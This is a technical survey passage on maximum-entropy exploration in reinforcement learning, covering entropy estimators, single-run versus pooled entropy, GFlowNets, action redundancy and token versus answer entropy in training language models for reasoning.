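Density models are hard to fit when a state consists of many continuous numbers. Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli (2020), in *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate*, use the distances between sampled states instead. Let V_i be the volume of the ball around state i that just reaches its k-th nearest neighbour. With n samples, the density near state i is roughly k/(nV_i), so the entropy is approximately

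(1/n) Σ log(nV_i/k) + log k − ψ(k),

where the last two terms correct a bias and ψ is the digamma function. States that are far from their neighbours raise the estimate.

The MEPOL algorithm collects a batch of runs with the current policy, then uses them to estimate the entropy of the states that a slightly different policy would visit. It weights each state by the ratio of the new to the old probability of the actions that led there. It changes the policy to increase this estimate until the state marginals of the old and new policies differ by a set amount, then collects new runs. The limit is necessary because the probability ratios multiply along a run. If the new policy is 5% more likely to take every one of 100 actions, the last state has a weight of about 130 before normalisation, and a few states can dominate the estimate.

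MEPOL produces one policy instead of a mixture. In a simulated task where a car has to climb a hill, it reached clearly higher entropy than the method of Hazan and colleagues. Mutti and colleagues also tried state marginal matching but could not get it to do significantly better than a random policy, although Lee and colleagues report faster exploration than with earlier methods. In their view it differs from Hazan and colleagues' method only in implementation, so the results probably differ more because the density model is hard to fit than because of the objective.

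In high dimensions, even the nearest neighbours can be far away, so a density estimate based on them averages over a wide region. If a thousand points are spread evenly over a unit square, a circle that contains one of them on average has a radius of 0.018. In a ten-dimensional unit cube, the equivalent ball has a radius of 0.46, which makes it nearly as wide as the cube.

Jiao, Gao and Han (2017), in *The Nearest Neighbor Information Estimator is Adaptively Near Minimax Rate-Optimal*, prove that the worst-case error for n independent samples in d dimensions is at most proportional to

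n^(−s/(s+d)) · log(n + 1) + n^(−1/2),

where s, between 0 and 2, measures the smoothness of the density. No other estimator can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. For densities with s = 1, *On the consistency of the Kozachenko-Leonenko entropy estimate* (2021) gives a matching rate, with an exponent of −1/(d + 1) when d is above 1. The next table shows how much larger the sample has to be to halve the error, ignoring logarithms.

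| Dimensions of the state | Factor for s = 1 | Factor for s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 64 |
| 29 | about 1 billion | about 46,000 |

Hazan and colleagues reduced the 29 state dimensions of their simulated ant to seven before counting visits, so the objective depends partly on what they chose to keep.

The table is pessimistic in one way, because an agent only needs to rank policies by entropy, and an error common to all of them does not change the ranking. But the states along a run are not independent samples, so the theorem does not directly cover the data an agent collects.

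Many agents use a simpler version that turns each distance into a reward. *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration* (2021) does this for high-dimensional observations, using nearest-neighbour estimation. The reward in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Value-Conditional State Entropy Exploration* (2023) omits the estimator's constants and adds 1 to the distance before taking the logarithm, for numerical stability.

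Adding 1 inside the logarithm changes the objective at short distances. Increasing the distance from 0.01 to 0.1 raises log(distance) by 2.30 but log(1 + distance) by only 0.085. The reward is also based on the entropy of the stored states, which can differ from the entropy of the current policy's state marginal because many stored states come from older policies.

### Solving for the steady state directly

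All of these methods have to sample new runs or re-estimate visits as the policy changes. Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni avoid this with EVE, a method related to the eigenvector calculation for the maximal entropy random walk. The share of time that walk spends at node i is proportional to ψ_i², which gives the 14% at each end of the four-node line. One factor of ψ_i reflects the paths leading from the node, and the other the paths leading to it. If moves are not reversible, the two factors differ, and the long-run share of a state-action pair becomes a product u(s,a)v(s,a).

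EVE sets the reward to −log[u(s,a)v(s,a)], so that the reward always agrees with the visits it produces. Eliminating v leaves an equation for u alone. In its simplest form, the algorithm applies the update

u(s,a) ← √[F(s,a)/B(s,a)]

until the values settle. F is the average of u over the state-action pairs that can follow (s,a), and B is the sum of 1/u over the pairs that can precede it, weighted by their probability of leading there. Both use the transition probabilities and a reference policy. A pair with few ways in has a small B and therefore a large u, which makes the agent more likely to choose it.

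Adamczyk and his co-authors prove that the updates converge to a unique solution, up to scale, if the agent can get from every state to every other and the environment does not force it into a fixed cycle. That solution maximises state-action entropy minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy. To remove the effect of the penalty, they make the solution the new reference policy and start again. They prove that the entropy never falls from one round to the next.

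In a grid world where stepping off a cliff sends the agent back to the start, EVE came close to the highest conceivable entropy, the log of the number of state-action pairs. It needed fewer iterations than the alternatives, including Hazan and colleagues' algorithm. Some of the other methods oscillated until the researchers made the reward change more slowly. However, the comparison counts updates to the value function, and EVE had the full transition matrix. An agent in an unfamiliar environment would first have to learn that matrix, including which states lead to each state. The current method also requires deterministic transitions.

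EVE's objective also differs from Hazan and colleagues' main example because it includes the actions. The four-node line has six possible moves, and the generic random walk makes all of them equally often, so it has the maximum state-action entropy, log 6. From an inner node, this walk steps inward with probability 0.5, compared with 0.618 when maximizing trajectory entropy and a probability approaching zero when maximizing state entropy.

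### Rewarding the spread of future visits

Another way to avoid collecting new runs is to change the distribution whose entropy is rewarded. In *Maximum-Entropy Exploration with Future State-Action Visitation Measures* (Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst, 2026), the bonus for taking action a in state s is the entropy of the states and actions the agent visits afterwards, with later visits discounted. The designer can also use features of the states, such as the agent's position, and a target other than the uniform distribution.

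The distribution of future visits satisfies a recursion. It gives weight 1 − γ to the next state-action pair and weight γ to the visits that follow that pair. Bolland and colleagues prove that each application of this recursion to an estimate multiplies the estimate's error by at most γ, in a suitable norm. An agent can therefore learn the distribution from individual stored transitions, much as it learns ordinary values, even if a different policy produced those transitions.

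They also prove that the average of the bonus is at most the entropy of the overall marginal plus a correction that vanishes as γ approaches 1, provided the agent's behaviour settles into a steady state. When the correction is small, high entropy of future visits therefore implies high overall entropy, but the converse does not hold. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to enter one of two sealed rooms with eight cells each, and then visits that room's cells evenly. The overall marginal has 4 bits of entropy over the cells, but once the agent is inside a room, its future visits have only 3 bits.

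The experiments compared three versions of soft actor-critic in grid mazes. One used only the standard bonus for action entropy, another added a bonus for the entropy of the overall marginal distribution of the agent's positions, and the third added a bonus for the entropy of its future positions. Without task rewards, all three covered some mazes about equally well, mostly because a random starting position already spread the visits. In the harder mazes, agents trained with the marginal bonus had the most even coverage across runs. Agents trained with the future-position bonus came close and learned much faster. They also usually had the widest spread within a run, though agents with the marginal bonus sometimes caught up by the end of training.

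In practice, Bolland and colleagues depart from the theory by omitting some of the weights that correct for old data, so the estimated future partly reflects earlier policies. Learning became unstable when γ was close to 1, and they also had to keep the bonus for action entropy in both state-based methods to stabilise them. When the agents also had a task reward, the state bonuses sped up learning in some mazes but did not significantly improve the return with the best settings.

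## Spread within one run and spread across many runs

A state marginal averages an agent's visits over time and over runs, but the term "state entropy" doesn't specify how to take either average. Two policies can have the same state entropy even if one covers the environment in every run and the other covers it only when we pool many runs.

### Four averages over time

*The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) lists the averages used by eleven methods. Seven weight all steps of a finite run equally, two discount later steps, and two use the stationary (steady-state) distribution. Tiapkin and colleagues instead treat each step separately.

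A discounted average gives more weight to variety near the start. With γ = 0.9, the first ten readings carry 65% of the weight, and a room that takes 50 steps to reach can never account for more than about 0.5% of the marginal, however long the agent stays there. In the Left/Right example, if the agent stays in its end state forever, the policy that maximises discounted state entropy goes right with odds of 2^γ to 1. Raising γ therefore moves the probability of going right up towards 2/3, as lengthening the final stay did earlier.

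The stationary distribution gives no weight to states that the agent passes through only once, and it doesn't depend on how long the agent takes to move among the states. On the four-node line, the walk that stepped inward with probability 0.01 had almost the maximum state entropy. But it crosses the middle only about once in 200 steps, so nine out of ten 20-step runs that start at one end visit only two of the four nodes. Mutti and colleagues mention this problem of slow mixing, and one of the two stationary methods on their list accounts for mixing time as well as entropy. An equal average over a finite run partly avoids the problem, because in at least some runs the agent has to reach all the states before the run ends.

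Computing the entropy of visited states separately at each step favours an agent whose location is hard to predict, even for someone who knows the time. Tiapkin and colleagues think this version is slightly more appropriate when the transition probabilities change from step to step. If traffic depends on the hour, for example, an agent that drives down a street only at nine learns nothing about traffic there at noon.

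### One run or the average run

Let d(s) be the share of its steps that an agent spends in state s during one particular run. This share varies from run to run, and its expected value is the state marginal ρ(s). We can average over runs first and then take the entropy, or do it the other way round:

- state entropy: H(ρ) = H(E[d])
- expected single-run entropy: E[H(d)]

Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin at the start, enters one of two rooms and stays there. If each room is one state, the marginal state distribution across runs is half and half, so its entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two states. Each run visits only one room, so the single-run entropy is zero.

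The two quantities differ by the average KL divergence of a run from the average run:

H(ρ) = E[H(d)] + E[D(d‖ρ)].

State entropy is therefore never lower than the average entropy within a single run, and a policy can raise it by covering more states in each run or by making its runs differ from one another. In the earlier example of the two sealed rooms, 3 of the 4 bits came from moving around inside a room and 1 came from the coin toss.

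There are also intermediate cases, in which we pool the visits from a fixed number of runs before computing the entropy. For the coin-tossing agent with single-state rooms, the expected result is:

| Runs pooled | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected entropy (bits) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

An ordinary reward has the same expected average however many runs we pool, because it is linear in the visits. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2024) studies the gap for nonlinear objectives and gives lower bounds proportional to 1/K, where K is the number of runs. This fits the table, where the gap is 0.08 bits for ten runs and less than 0.01 for a hundred.

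Santos and colleagues show that whether the gap disappears in long enough runs depends on how each run is averaged over time. With discounting, the gap can remain even for infinitely long runs, because the first few steps keep their weight and chance events in them never average out. With long-run averages, the gap disappears if every policy eventually settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting. It can remain if a run may get trapped in one of several such sets, as in the two rooms.

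When they added a small chance of jumping to any other state, the gap vanished for long-run averages in all three of their test environments, but not with discounting. However, closing the gap can take a very long run. If the agent in the two rooms changes room with a probability of one in a million per step, it spends half its time in each room over an infinite run, but in 99.9% of 1,000-step runs it never leaves the first room.

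### When the agent has to remember

Most work on state entropy uses memoryless policies, which choose an action from the current state and perhaps the time step. Mutti and colleagues prove that memory cannot increase state entropy, whichever of the stationary, discounted or finite-run averages we use. Given any policy with memory, we can build a memoryless copy from its visit frequencies, as before, but now separately for each time step:

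π′_t(a|s) = P(s_t = s, a_t = a) / P(s_t = s).

The two policies start with the same state distribution, and if their distributions match at one step, they also match at the next. So their distributions are equal at every step, and so are all the averages over time.

Two policies with the same state entropy can produce quite different runs. Mutti and colleagues describe an agent that starts between two rooms and has just enough time to tour both, passing through the middle again between tours. An agent with memory can toss a coin to choose its first room and then tour the other one. Across all runs, it goes left half the time on each of its two departures from the middle. A memoryless policy that copies these frequencies has to toss a coin both times, so in half its runs it tours the same room twice. If we count only which room the agent is in, both policies have a state entropy of 1 bit,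 but the memoryless policy's expected single-run entropy is only 0.5 bits.

Their main theorem is that some deterministic policy with memory is always optimal for single-run entropy. A memoryless policy does strictly worse from any point in a run where the best memoryless policies would have to randomise. They randomise because the right action depends on where the agent has been, while a memoryless policy depends only on the current state.

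The proof turns the problem into ordinary reinforcement learning by treating the whole history as the state and giving a single reward at the end of each run, equal to that run's entropy. This works because expected single-run entropy, unlike state entropy, is linear in the probabilities of whole runs.

The case for memory is weaker in deterministic environments. If the starting state is fixed and each action has only one possible outcome, a fixed list of actions produces the best run, and a policy that knows the time can follow that list. For example, an agent between two rooms could go left at the first step and right at the halfway point. An agent needs memory beyond a clock only when chance affects where it ends up, so that it can reach the same state at the same time through different histories.

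Mutti and colleagues tested the theorem in two environments with three states each. The first is a simplified version of the two rooms, with runs of 9 steps. The policy with memory always produced the best possible run because, from the middle state, it went to the side it had not just come from. The memoryless policy chose a side at random and often went back to the one it had just left. The second environment, River Swim, has runs of 10 steps and a far state that is hard to reach. Both policies reached that state equally well, but only the one with memory then evened out its visits to the other states. The memoryless policies in these tests had no clock, which probably accounts for the whole difference in the first environment. River Swim is better evidence because its transitions are random.

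### The cost of remembering

The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the run. With three states and ten steps, there are up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of states. Mutti and colleagues prove that finding the best policy for single-run entropy is NP-hard, by a chain of reductions from the logic problem 3SAT. So no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

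This is a worst-case result. The entropy of a run doesn't depend on the order of the visits, so the agent only has to remember how often it has visited each state, which shrinks the problem. A complete run has 66 possible tallies with three states and ten steps, but about 10³⁶ with 43 states and 100 steps.

Another option is to remember only the last few states. Mutti and colleagues note that the current and previous states are enough in the simplified two rooms, whereas River Swim requires remembering the whole run to avoid any loss. A planner can also search ahead from its current situation instead of computing a full policy. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (2025) does this with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations, and proves that this finds the optimal action at each step if the search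 is long enough.

Jain, Lehnert and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum State Entropy Exploration using Predecessor and Successor Representations*, train a neural network to sweep an environment within one run. Their agent keeps a weighted record η of its past visits. For each available action a, a recurrent network reads the history and predicts the future visits ψ(a). The agent then takes the action with the highest value of

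H(η + ψ(a)).

The prediction matters because an action can lead to a new state and still be a mistake. In the paper's example, an agent on a four-by-four grid starts in the top left corner and moves right twice and down once. Moving right again would take it to an unvisited cell, but it could then no longer visit every cell without repeating one. If it moves left instead, it can visit all 16 cells in 15 steps in total.

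Within single runs, the agent's state visits had 20–50% higher entropy than those of Hazan and colleagues' algorithm, which uses memoryless policies. In mazes with two and four rooms, the agent covered essentially every state in one run, while the memoryless agent covered 50–60%. The memoryless agent reached full coverage only when Jain and colleagues pooled ten or more of its runs. Giving it a recurrent network did not help, as expected from the theorem on state entropy, which shows that an agent scored on its average distribution gains nothing from memory.

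Their formula differs from single-run entropy because ψ averages over possible futures before the agent computes the entropy. Suppose a door leads at random to one of two rooms and locks behind the agent. The predicted visits are split evenly between the rooms, so the formula assigns the door one bit of entropy, although the agent will see only one room. In a deterministic environment with a deterministic policy, only one future is possible, so the averaging has no effect.

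The agent also discounts visits, giving less weight to those further from the present, whether past or future. Without discounting, two routes that each repeat one cell get the same score, but with a discount factor of 0.9, the route that repeats a cell later scores higher. Jain and colleagues tried four factors in the four-room maze, and the agent reliably completed its search only with 0.95.

### A detour instead of variety

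An agent can maximise single-run entropy by accident. Algorithms estimate state entropy from a limited batch of runs, and an estimate from only one run cannot reflect differences between runs.

Ashlag and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a two-by-six grid where the agent receives a reward only at the goal. An agent that maximises reward plus the entropy of a single run tends to take the longest possible route to the goal every time, because that route visits the most cells. Ashlag and colleagues wanted state entropy to spread the agent over several good routes instead.

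Suppose the start and goal are in opposite corners. A run that visits n cells once each has log₂ n bits of entropy. Each of the six shortest routes has seven cells, so a run along any of them scores 2.81 bits. Choosing among them at random does not change that score. The longest route without repeats zigzags through 11 cells and scores 3.46 bits. If we pool many runs instead, an even mixture of the six short routes scores 3.40 bits, nearly as much as the zigzag, and each run takes six moves instead of ten. The single-run estimate therefore favours a fixed detour, even though varying among the short routes would score almost as high on the pooled estimate. This is a toy example, but the same incentive exists whenever a batch is small.

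### Resets, a single deployment and many copies

If an agent collects data in a simulator that it can reset thousands of times, the appropriate objective is the entropy of the states visited, pooled across runs. These runs should be as long as the ones the agent will actually have. The agent needs no memory, and it does no harm if a single run covers only one room.

A robot that searches a building once cannot rely on later runs to visit the rooms it missed. Mutti and colleagues recommend policies with memory when data are hard to collect or the environment cannot be reset. Single-run entropy is the better objective in these cases, even though it is harder to maximise. State entropy is an adequate substitute only if the run is long enough for its visits to approach the average across many runs.

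When several copies work at the same time, the answer depends on whether they can have different policies. Two copies that each toss a coin to choose a room will choose the same one half the time, which gives the 0.50 bits in the table. If we assign one copy to each room, the pooled entropy is always 1 bit, and neither copy has to act randomly.

De Paola, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diversity In Parallel Agents*, train teams in this way. Each copy has its own policy, and all share one score, the entropy of the team's pooled visits when each copy makes one run. If m copies visit entirely separate states, the pooled entropy exceeds their average individual entropy by log m. In grid worlds with 43 states, teams of two and six copies achieved higher entropy and visited more states than a single policy that made the same number of runs. The data varied little between repetitions,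 which suggests that each copy behaved almost deterministically. An agent that learned only from stored data could also reach more goals when a team had collected it. *K-Myriad* (2026) also aims for diversity and high entropy across parallel copies of an environment.

When every copy of the agent must run the same policy and has no information about which copy it is, only randomness can make the copies behave differently. State entropy measured across copies rewards such differences. Maximising single-run entropy could make every copy follow the same route, and if that route were blocked, they would all fail.

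## What counts as a different action, path or state

The entropy of a die depends on what we record. If we record the number rolled, a fair die has 2.585 bits of entropy, the most any six-sided die can have. If we record only whether it shows six, the fair die has 0.650 bits, and a die loaded to show six half the time has the most entropy.

Every entropy depends in this way on a base measure: the partition, units or reference distribution relative to which we compute it. We can write the base measure into the formula by giving every outcome a weight m(x):

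H_m(p) = −Σ p(x) log [p(x)/m(x)].

Shannon's formula sets every weight to 1. If nothing else restricts p, H_m is highest when p(x) is proportional to m(x). For example, with weights of 1 for "six" and 5 for "not six", the fair die again maximizes H_m. For continuous quantities, units of length or volume replace the weights.

So far we have taken the lists of actions, paths and states as given. Changing any of them can change the optimal policy, even if the agent's abilities and environment stay the same.

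### Copying a button

Suppose an engineer adds a second button to a control panel and wires it to a motor that already has one. The agent can do exactly what it could do before, and the highest achievable reward is the same, but soft reinforcement learning now gives a different policy. If k buttons have the same effect, they have the same value Q, and their combined weight in the softmax is

k · exp(Q/α) = exp[(Q + α log k)/α].

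Having k copies of an action therefore changes behaviour exactly as a reward of α log k for taking that action would.

*Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) illustrates the problem with three actions, two of which lead to the same state. Maximising action entropy gives each action a probability of 1/3. The agent then reaches the shared state two thirds of the time, so the next state has 0.918 bits of entropy. This entropy reaches its maximum of 1 bit only when the agent takes the action that leads elsewhere half the time, and the other half can be divided between the two equivalent actions in any proportion.

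They propose rewarding the entropy of the next state instead, and split the contribution of each action a into two terms:

H(P(·|s,a)) + D(P(·|s,a) ‖ P(·|s,π)).

P(·|s,π) is the distribution of the next state if we know the policy but not which action it chose. The entropy on the left, which the paper calls model entropy, is the environment's own randomness. The divergence on the right measures how much the action's outcome differs from the policy's average outcome. The paper calls it action redundancy, which is confusing because it is small for redundant actions and the agents try to make it large. In a deterministic environment, the model entropy is zero and the divergence is −log of the total probability of all actions with the same effect as the chosen one. This is the usual action-entropy bonus after merging equivalent actions.

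Baram and colleagues keep only the divergence, because model entropy is hard to estimate and they consider it undesirable when the aim is to control the environment. To estimate the divergence, they train a network to predict the action from the states before and after it. In the three-action example with uniform choices, seeing the shared state raises the probability of each equivalent action from 1/3 to 1/2, which gives a bonus of log₂ 1.5 = 0.585 bits. The remaining action is certain once we see its result, so its bonus is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits.

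The experiment used a four-room grid with the start in the bottom right corner and the goal in the top left. The agent had one action each for up, down and left, but n copies of "right". With 35 copies, an agent that chooses uniformly picks right 92% of the time and left fewer than three times, on average, in a 100-step run. As n increased, ordinary soft actor-critic stayed near the start and failed to reach the goal, while the version with the redundancy term still reached it.

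Redundant actions can arise by accident. On Atari games, Baram and colleagues let agents choose pairs of consecutive moves as single actions, which creates many actions with the same result. Accounting for this redundancy generally improved scores. On simulated robots, it helped considerably when rewards were sparse but made little difference when they were frequent. That makes sense if the distortion from redundancy acts like an added reward of α log k, which matters less when the task itself provides plenty of reward.

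Merging actions by their results requires deciding when two results are the same. If every button lit its own lamp and the state included the lamps, all 35 copies of "right" would count as different again. The method also compares only the next state, so two actions that lead to different states count as different even if both states lead to the same state one step later.

### Many ways to build the same molecule

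An agent can design a molecule by adding fragments one at a time and receiving a reward r(x) for the finished molecule x. Every action has a certain outcome, so soft reinforcement learning gives each path to x a probability proportional to exp(r(x)/α). Adding up the n(x) paths that end at x gives

P(x) ∝ n(x) · exp(r(x)/α).

*Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) points out this bias and warns that it can grow exponentially with path length, which favours large molecules. If an object consists of k distinct parts and the agent can add them in any order, there are k! paths to it, or 120 for five parts and about 3.6 million for ten. With equal rewards, the agent would build a given ten-part object 30,240 times as often as a given five-part one.

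*Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2024) uses an example with three molecules. The agent starts with fragment F or G. From F it can make molecule 1 or 2, and from G it can make molecule 2 or 3, so two paths lead to molecule 2. Suppose exp(r/α) is 3 for molecule 1, 2 for molecule 2 and 1 for molecule 3.

| Molecule | exp(r/α) | Paths | Soft reinforcement learning | In proportion to exp(r/α) |
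|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 12.5% | 16.7% |

The agent makes molecule 2 most often, although molecule 1 has the higher reward.

Bengio and colleagues designed generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, to produce the last column. *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) explains them using a liquid that flows from the start to the finished objects. In the example, 6 units enter at the start, and 3, 2 and 1 units must leave at molecules 1, 2 and 3. One solution sends 4 units through F, with 3 going to molecule 1 and 1 to molecule 2, and 2 units through G, with 1 each going to molecules 2 and 3. The agent chooses each action in proportion to its flow, so it starts with F two thirds of the time. Molecule 2 receives 2 units in total, however many paths lead to it. A neural network learns the flows by reducing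 the mismatch between the flow into each state and the flow out of it.

*Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues, 2023) showed that soft reinforcement learning can sample in this way even when an object has several paths, which was long thought impossible. Only the rewards have to change: the designer chooses a backward policy P_B(s|s′), the probability that the agent came to s′ from s, and adds α log P_B(s|s′) to the reward for that step. A path to x then has weight exp(r(x)/α) times its backward probability. The backward probabilities of all the paths to x sum to 1, so the paths' total weight is exp(r(x)/α), which does not depend on n(x).

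For molecule 2, a backward policy that gives F and G probability 1/2 each divides the weight of 2 into 1 and 1. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 instead, the agent would make each of the three molecules as often as before but would usually build molecule 2 from F. Deleu and colleagues prove that any backward policy gives the right end products, and that the designer can spread the rewards over the path in any way that keeps the total the same.

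We can also express the correction in terms of entropies. Without task rewards and at a temperature of 1, the corrected objective is

H(τ) + E[log P_B(τ|x)] = H(x) − E[D(P(τ|x) ‖ P_B(τ|x))],

where P(τ|x) is the distribution over the paths the agent actually takes to x. The agent can make the divergence zero, so the objective reduces to the entropy of the end products. In the Left/Right example, the correction gives each of the three actions leading to Y a penalty of log 3. The probability of Right falls from 4/5, the optimum for cumulative action entropy, to 2/3, the optimum for final-state entropy.

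The correction has to scale with the temperature. If we set α to 1/2 but add log P_B without multiplying it by α, each path to molecule 2 loses a factor of 4 instead of 2, and the agent makes molecule 2 too rarely. Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues note that earlier comparisons, in which soft reinforcement learning did worse than GFlowNets, used no correction and unsuitable temperatures. In their molecule experiment, with about 10¹⁶ states, a corrected soft algorithm found more distinct high-scoring molecules than three GFlowNet methods. A similarity threshold determined which molecules counted as distinct.

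Whether n(x) is a bias depends on the purpose. A chemist looking for varied drug candidates doesn't care about the order in which the agent attached the fragments. If she wanted varied ways of making a drug, she would want to count the paths. The GFlowNet method also doesn't determine which end products count as the same. Bengio, Jain and colleagues mention that SMILES, a text notation for molecules, allows several strings for one molecule. A GFlowNet that treated each string as a separate product would oversample the molecules with the most strings.

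### Different words for the same answer

A language model writes its response one token at a time, and only one sequence of choices leads to any given string. Soft reinforcement learning therefore has no path-count bias over strings. But people who use the model usually care about the answer, or the method behind it, and many strings can express the same one. By the chain rule,

H(string) = H(answer) + H(string|answer).

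Suppose a problem has two solution methods, and the model can phrase the first in 900 ways and the second in 100. Maximising the entropy of strings makes the model use the first method 90% of the time. The choice of method then has 0.469 bits of entropy instead of the maximum of 1 bit.

Measurements suggest that wording accounts for most of the entropy in practice. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reports token entropy and answer entropy for models trained on mathematics. On one benchmark, a model trained with a method called GSPO had an average entropy of 0.087 per token and 1.641 over its final answers. If we assume responses of 1,000 tokens and natural logarithms, the full responses had about 87 nats of entropy, less than 2% of which came from the answer. On another benchmark, the model's token entropy was lower, at 0.065, but its answer entropy was three times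 as high, at 4.878. However, the two measures agree when we compare training methods on the same benchmark, where a variant of GSPO had slightly more of both.

Token entropy and answer entropy can also move in opposite directions during training. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the final answer. Some models chose tokens more randomly after training, while their final answers became more concentrated. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports that answer entropy, measured over 256 responses per question, fell at every level of difficulty. On hard questions, the models often settled on a wrong answer.

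*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) varied the weight of the entropy bonus and found that token entropy and the diversity of responses rose and fell together, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. It measured diversity as the share of distinct five-token sequences. A paraphrase increases that share just as a new method of solution does, so the result mostly shows that token entropy tracks variety in wording.

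A bonus for token entropy has had mixed results. In *DyJR* (2026), average accuracy on six benchmarks was 29.7% with the bonus and 29.8% without it, while a method that preserved the probability of recently accepted responses reached 34.1%. One explanation, from *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), is that most tokens in a chain of reasoning have low entropy because the language largely fixes them. A uniform bonus makes these tokens more random too, instead of only the few at which the reasoning could branch. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025), an entropy bonus improved results on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle with many correct solutions, but hurt them on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems with less varied solutions.

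Rewarding the entropy of answers would not solve this. If a question has one correct answer, a perfect model has no answer entropy, and adding some means adding mistakes. We might instead want variety among valid strategies. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) uses the chain rule to divide the entropy of a response into uncertainty about whether it is correct, variety among wrong responses, variety among valid strategies, and variety in the wording of each strategy. The formula has further terms for responses that reach the right answer by invalid steps.

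Yu, Li and Wu trained two small models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using six methods. Token entropy did not predict which method would be most accurate. One method, GTPO, drove token entropy almost to zero early in training, yet the models still solved 61% and 71% of the MATH500 problems. When the researchers compared right and wrong responses to the same questions, the wrong ones had higher token entropy in all 12 comparisons, and clearly higher in 10. An entropy bonus would therefore preserve some entropy that comes from failed attempts.

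The effective number of strategies is the exponential of the strategy entropy, so two equally common strategies count as 2 and a 90–10 split counts as 1.38. After training, the smaller models retained between 83.7% and 99.9% of their original effective number, and the larger ones between 85.9% and 96.2%. Models that retained more strategies also tended to solve more problems at least once in 64 attempts. The rank correlation was 0.81 across the six small models and 1.0 across five of the larger ones, but this is weak evidence because each method had only one training run.

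High retention can also be misleading, because a model that started with 1.2 effective strategies and kept only one would still retain 83%. All of these figures depend on how we judge whether two solutions use the same strategy. If we counted completing the square and using the quadratic formula as one strategy, the entropy would be lower for the same responses.

### Coordinates, pixels and identical rooms

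States may seem less arbitrary than buttons or wordings, because they describe the world. But the same difficulty arises as soon as they are continuous. Suppose we describe a state s by new coordinates y = f(s), where each s has its own y. The differential entropy, h, becomes

h(y) = h(s) + E[log |det J(s)|],

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f and |det J| is the factor by which f stretches volumes near s.

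Changing from metres to centimetres stretches every region equally, so it adds a constant to the entropy and does not affect which policy is best. Units can still matter, for example when a designer fixes an entropy target. Soft actor-critic's default target of −1 nat corresponds to a uniform choice over just under a fifth of the range when actions run from −1 to 1, but only 9% if we rescale the same actions to run from −2 to 2.

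Units also affect entropy estimates based on distances between nearest neighbours. Suppose a robot's position varies over 10 metres and the angle of its arm over 90 degrees. If we measure the angle in degrees, it accounts for most of the distance between two typical states. In radians, it varies by only 1.57, so position accounts for most of the distance. The exact entropy would rank policies the same way in both cases, but an estimate from limited data may not.

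When f stretches some regions more than others, even the exact optimum changes. For example, we can describe the position of a robot on a circular floor with a radius of 1 metre by coordinates x and y, or by its distance r from the centre and an angle θ. The next table compares a policy that spreads the robot evenly over the floor's area with one that spreads it evenly over r and θ.

| Policy | Entropy in x and y (nats) | Entropy in r and θ (nats) | Time within half a metre of the centre |
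|---|---|---|---|
| Even over area | 1.145 | 1.645 | 25% |
| Even over r and θ | 0.838 | 1.838 | 50% |

Each policy has the maximum entropy in one set of coordinates but not in the other. Switching from x and y to r and θ has the same effect as adding a reward of −log r, which encourages the robot to stay near the centre. A designer might prefer x and y, which give equal areas equal weight, for a robot that mops the floor, and r and θ for an arm that has to practise turning and extending.

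Dividing the floor into cells makes the entropy depend on the choice of cells instead of the choice of coordinates. Discrete entropy also doesn't depend on the distance between cells. A robot that divides its time equally between two adjacent cells has 1 bit of state entropy, the same as one that divides its time equally between two cells at opposite ends of a building. Baram and colleagues mention this as a reason continuous environments need methods that account for the geometry of the states.

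The choice of variables can matter even more than the coordinates. For example, a robot might have four places to stand. In each of the first three, its camera always records a single picture, unique to that place. In the fourth, it faces a screen that shows one of 16 other pictures at random. To maximise the entropy of its position, the robot spends a quarter of its time in each place. To maximise the entropy of the camera image, it has to record all 19 pictures equally often, so it spends about 84% of its time in front of the screen.

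Many systems measure entropy over features that a neural network computes from the image. The objective then rewards variety only in what those features distinguish. If the network maps the 16 pictures to nearly the same features, the screen adds little entropy. If it maps two important places to the same features, the agent has no reason to visit both. If the network keeps learning while the agent explores, the objective changes during training.

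An agent that cannot observe the full state faces a further gap, between the entropy of its observations o and the entropy of the true states s. Expanding their joint entropy in both orders gives

H(s) = H(o) + H(s|o) − H(o|s).

H(s|o) is the uncertainty about the state that remains after an observation, and H(o|s) is the noise in the sensors.

Suppose a building has three identical grey rooms and a red one, and the robot observes only the colour of the room it is in. It maximises observation entropy, at 1 bit, by spending half its time in the red room, however it divides the other half among the grey rooms. State entropy is 1 bit if it spends that half in a single grey room and 1.79 bits if it divides it equally among all three. Dividing its time equally among all four rooms maximises state entropy at 2 bits but lowers observation entropy to 0.81 bits.

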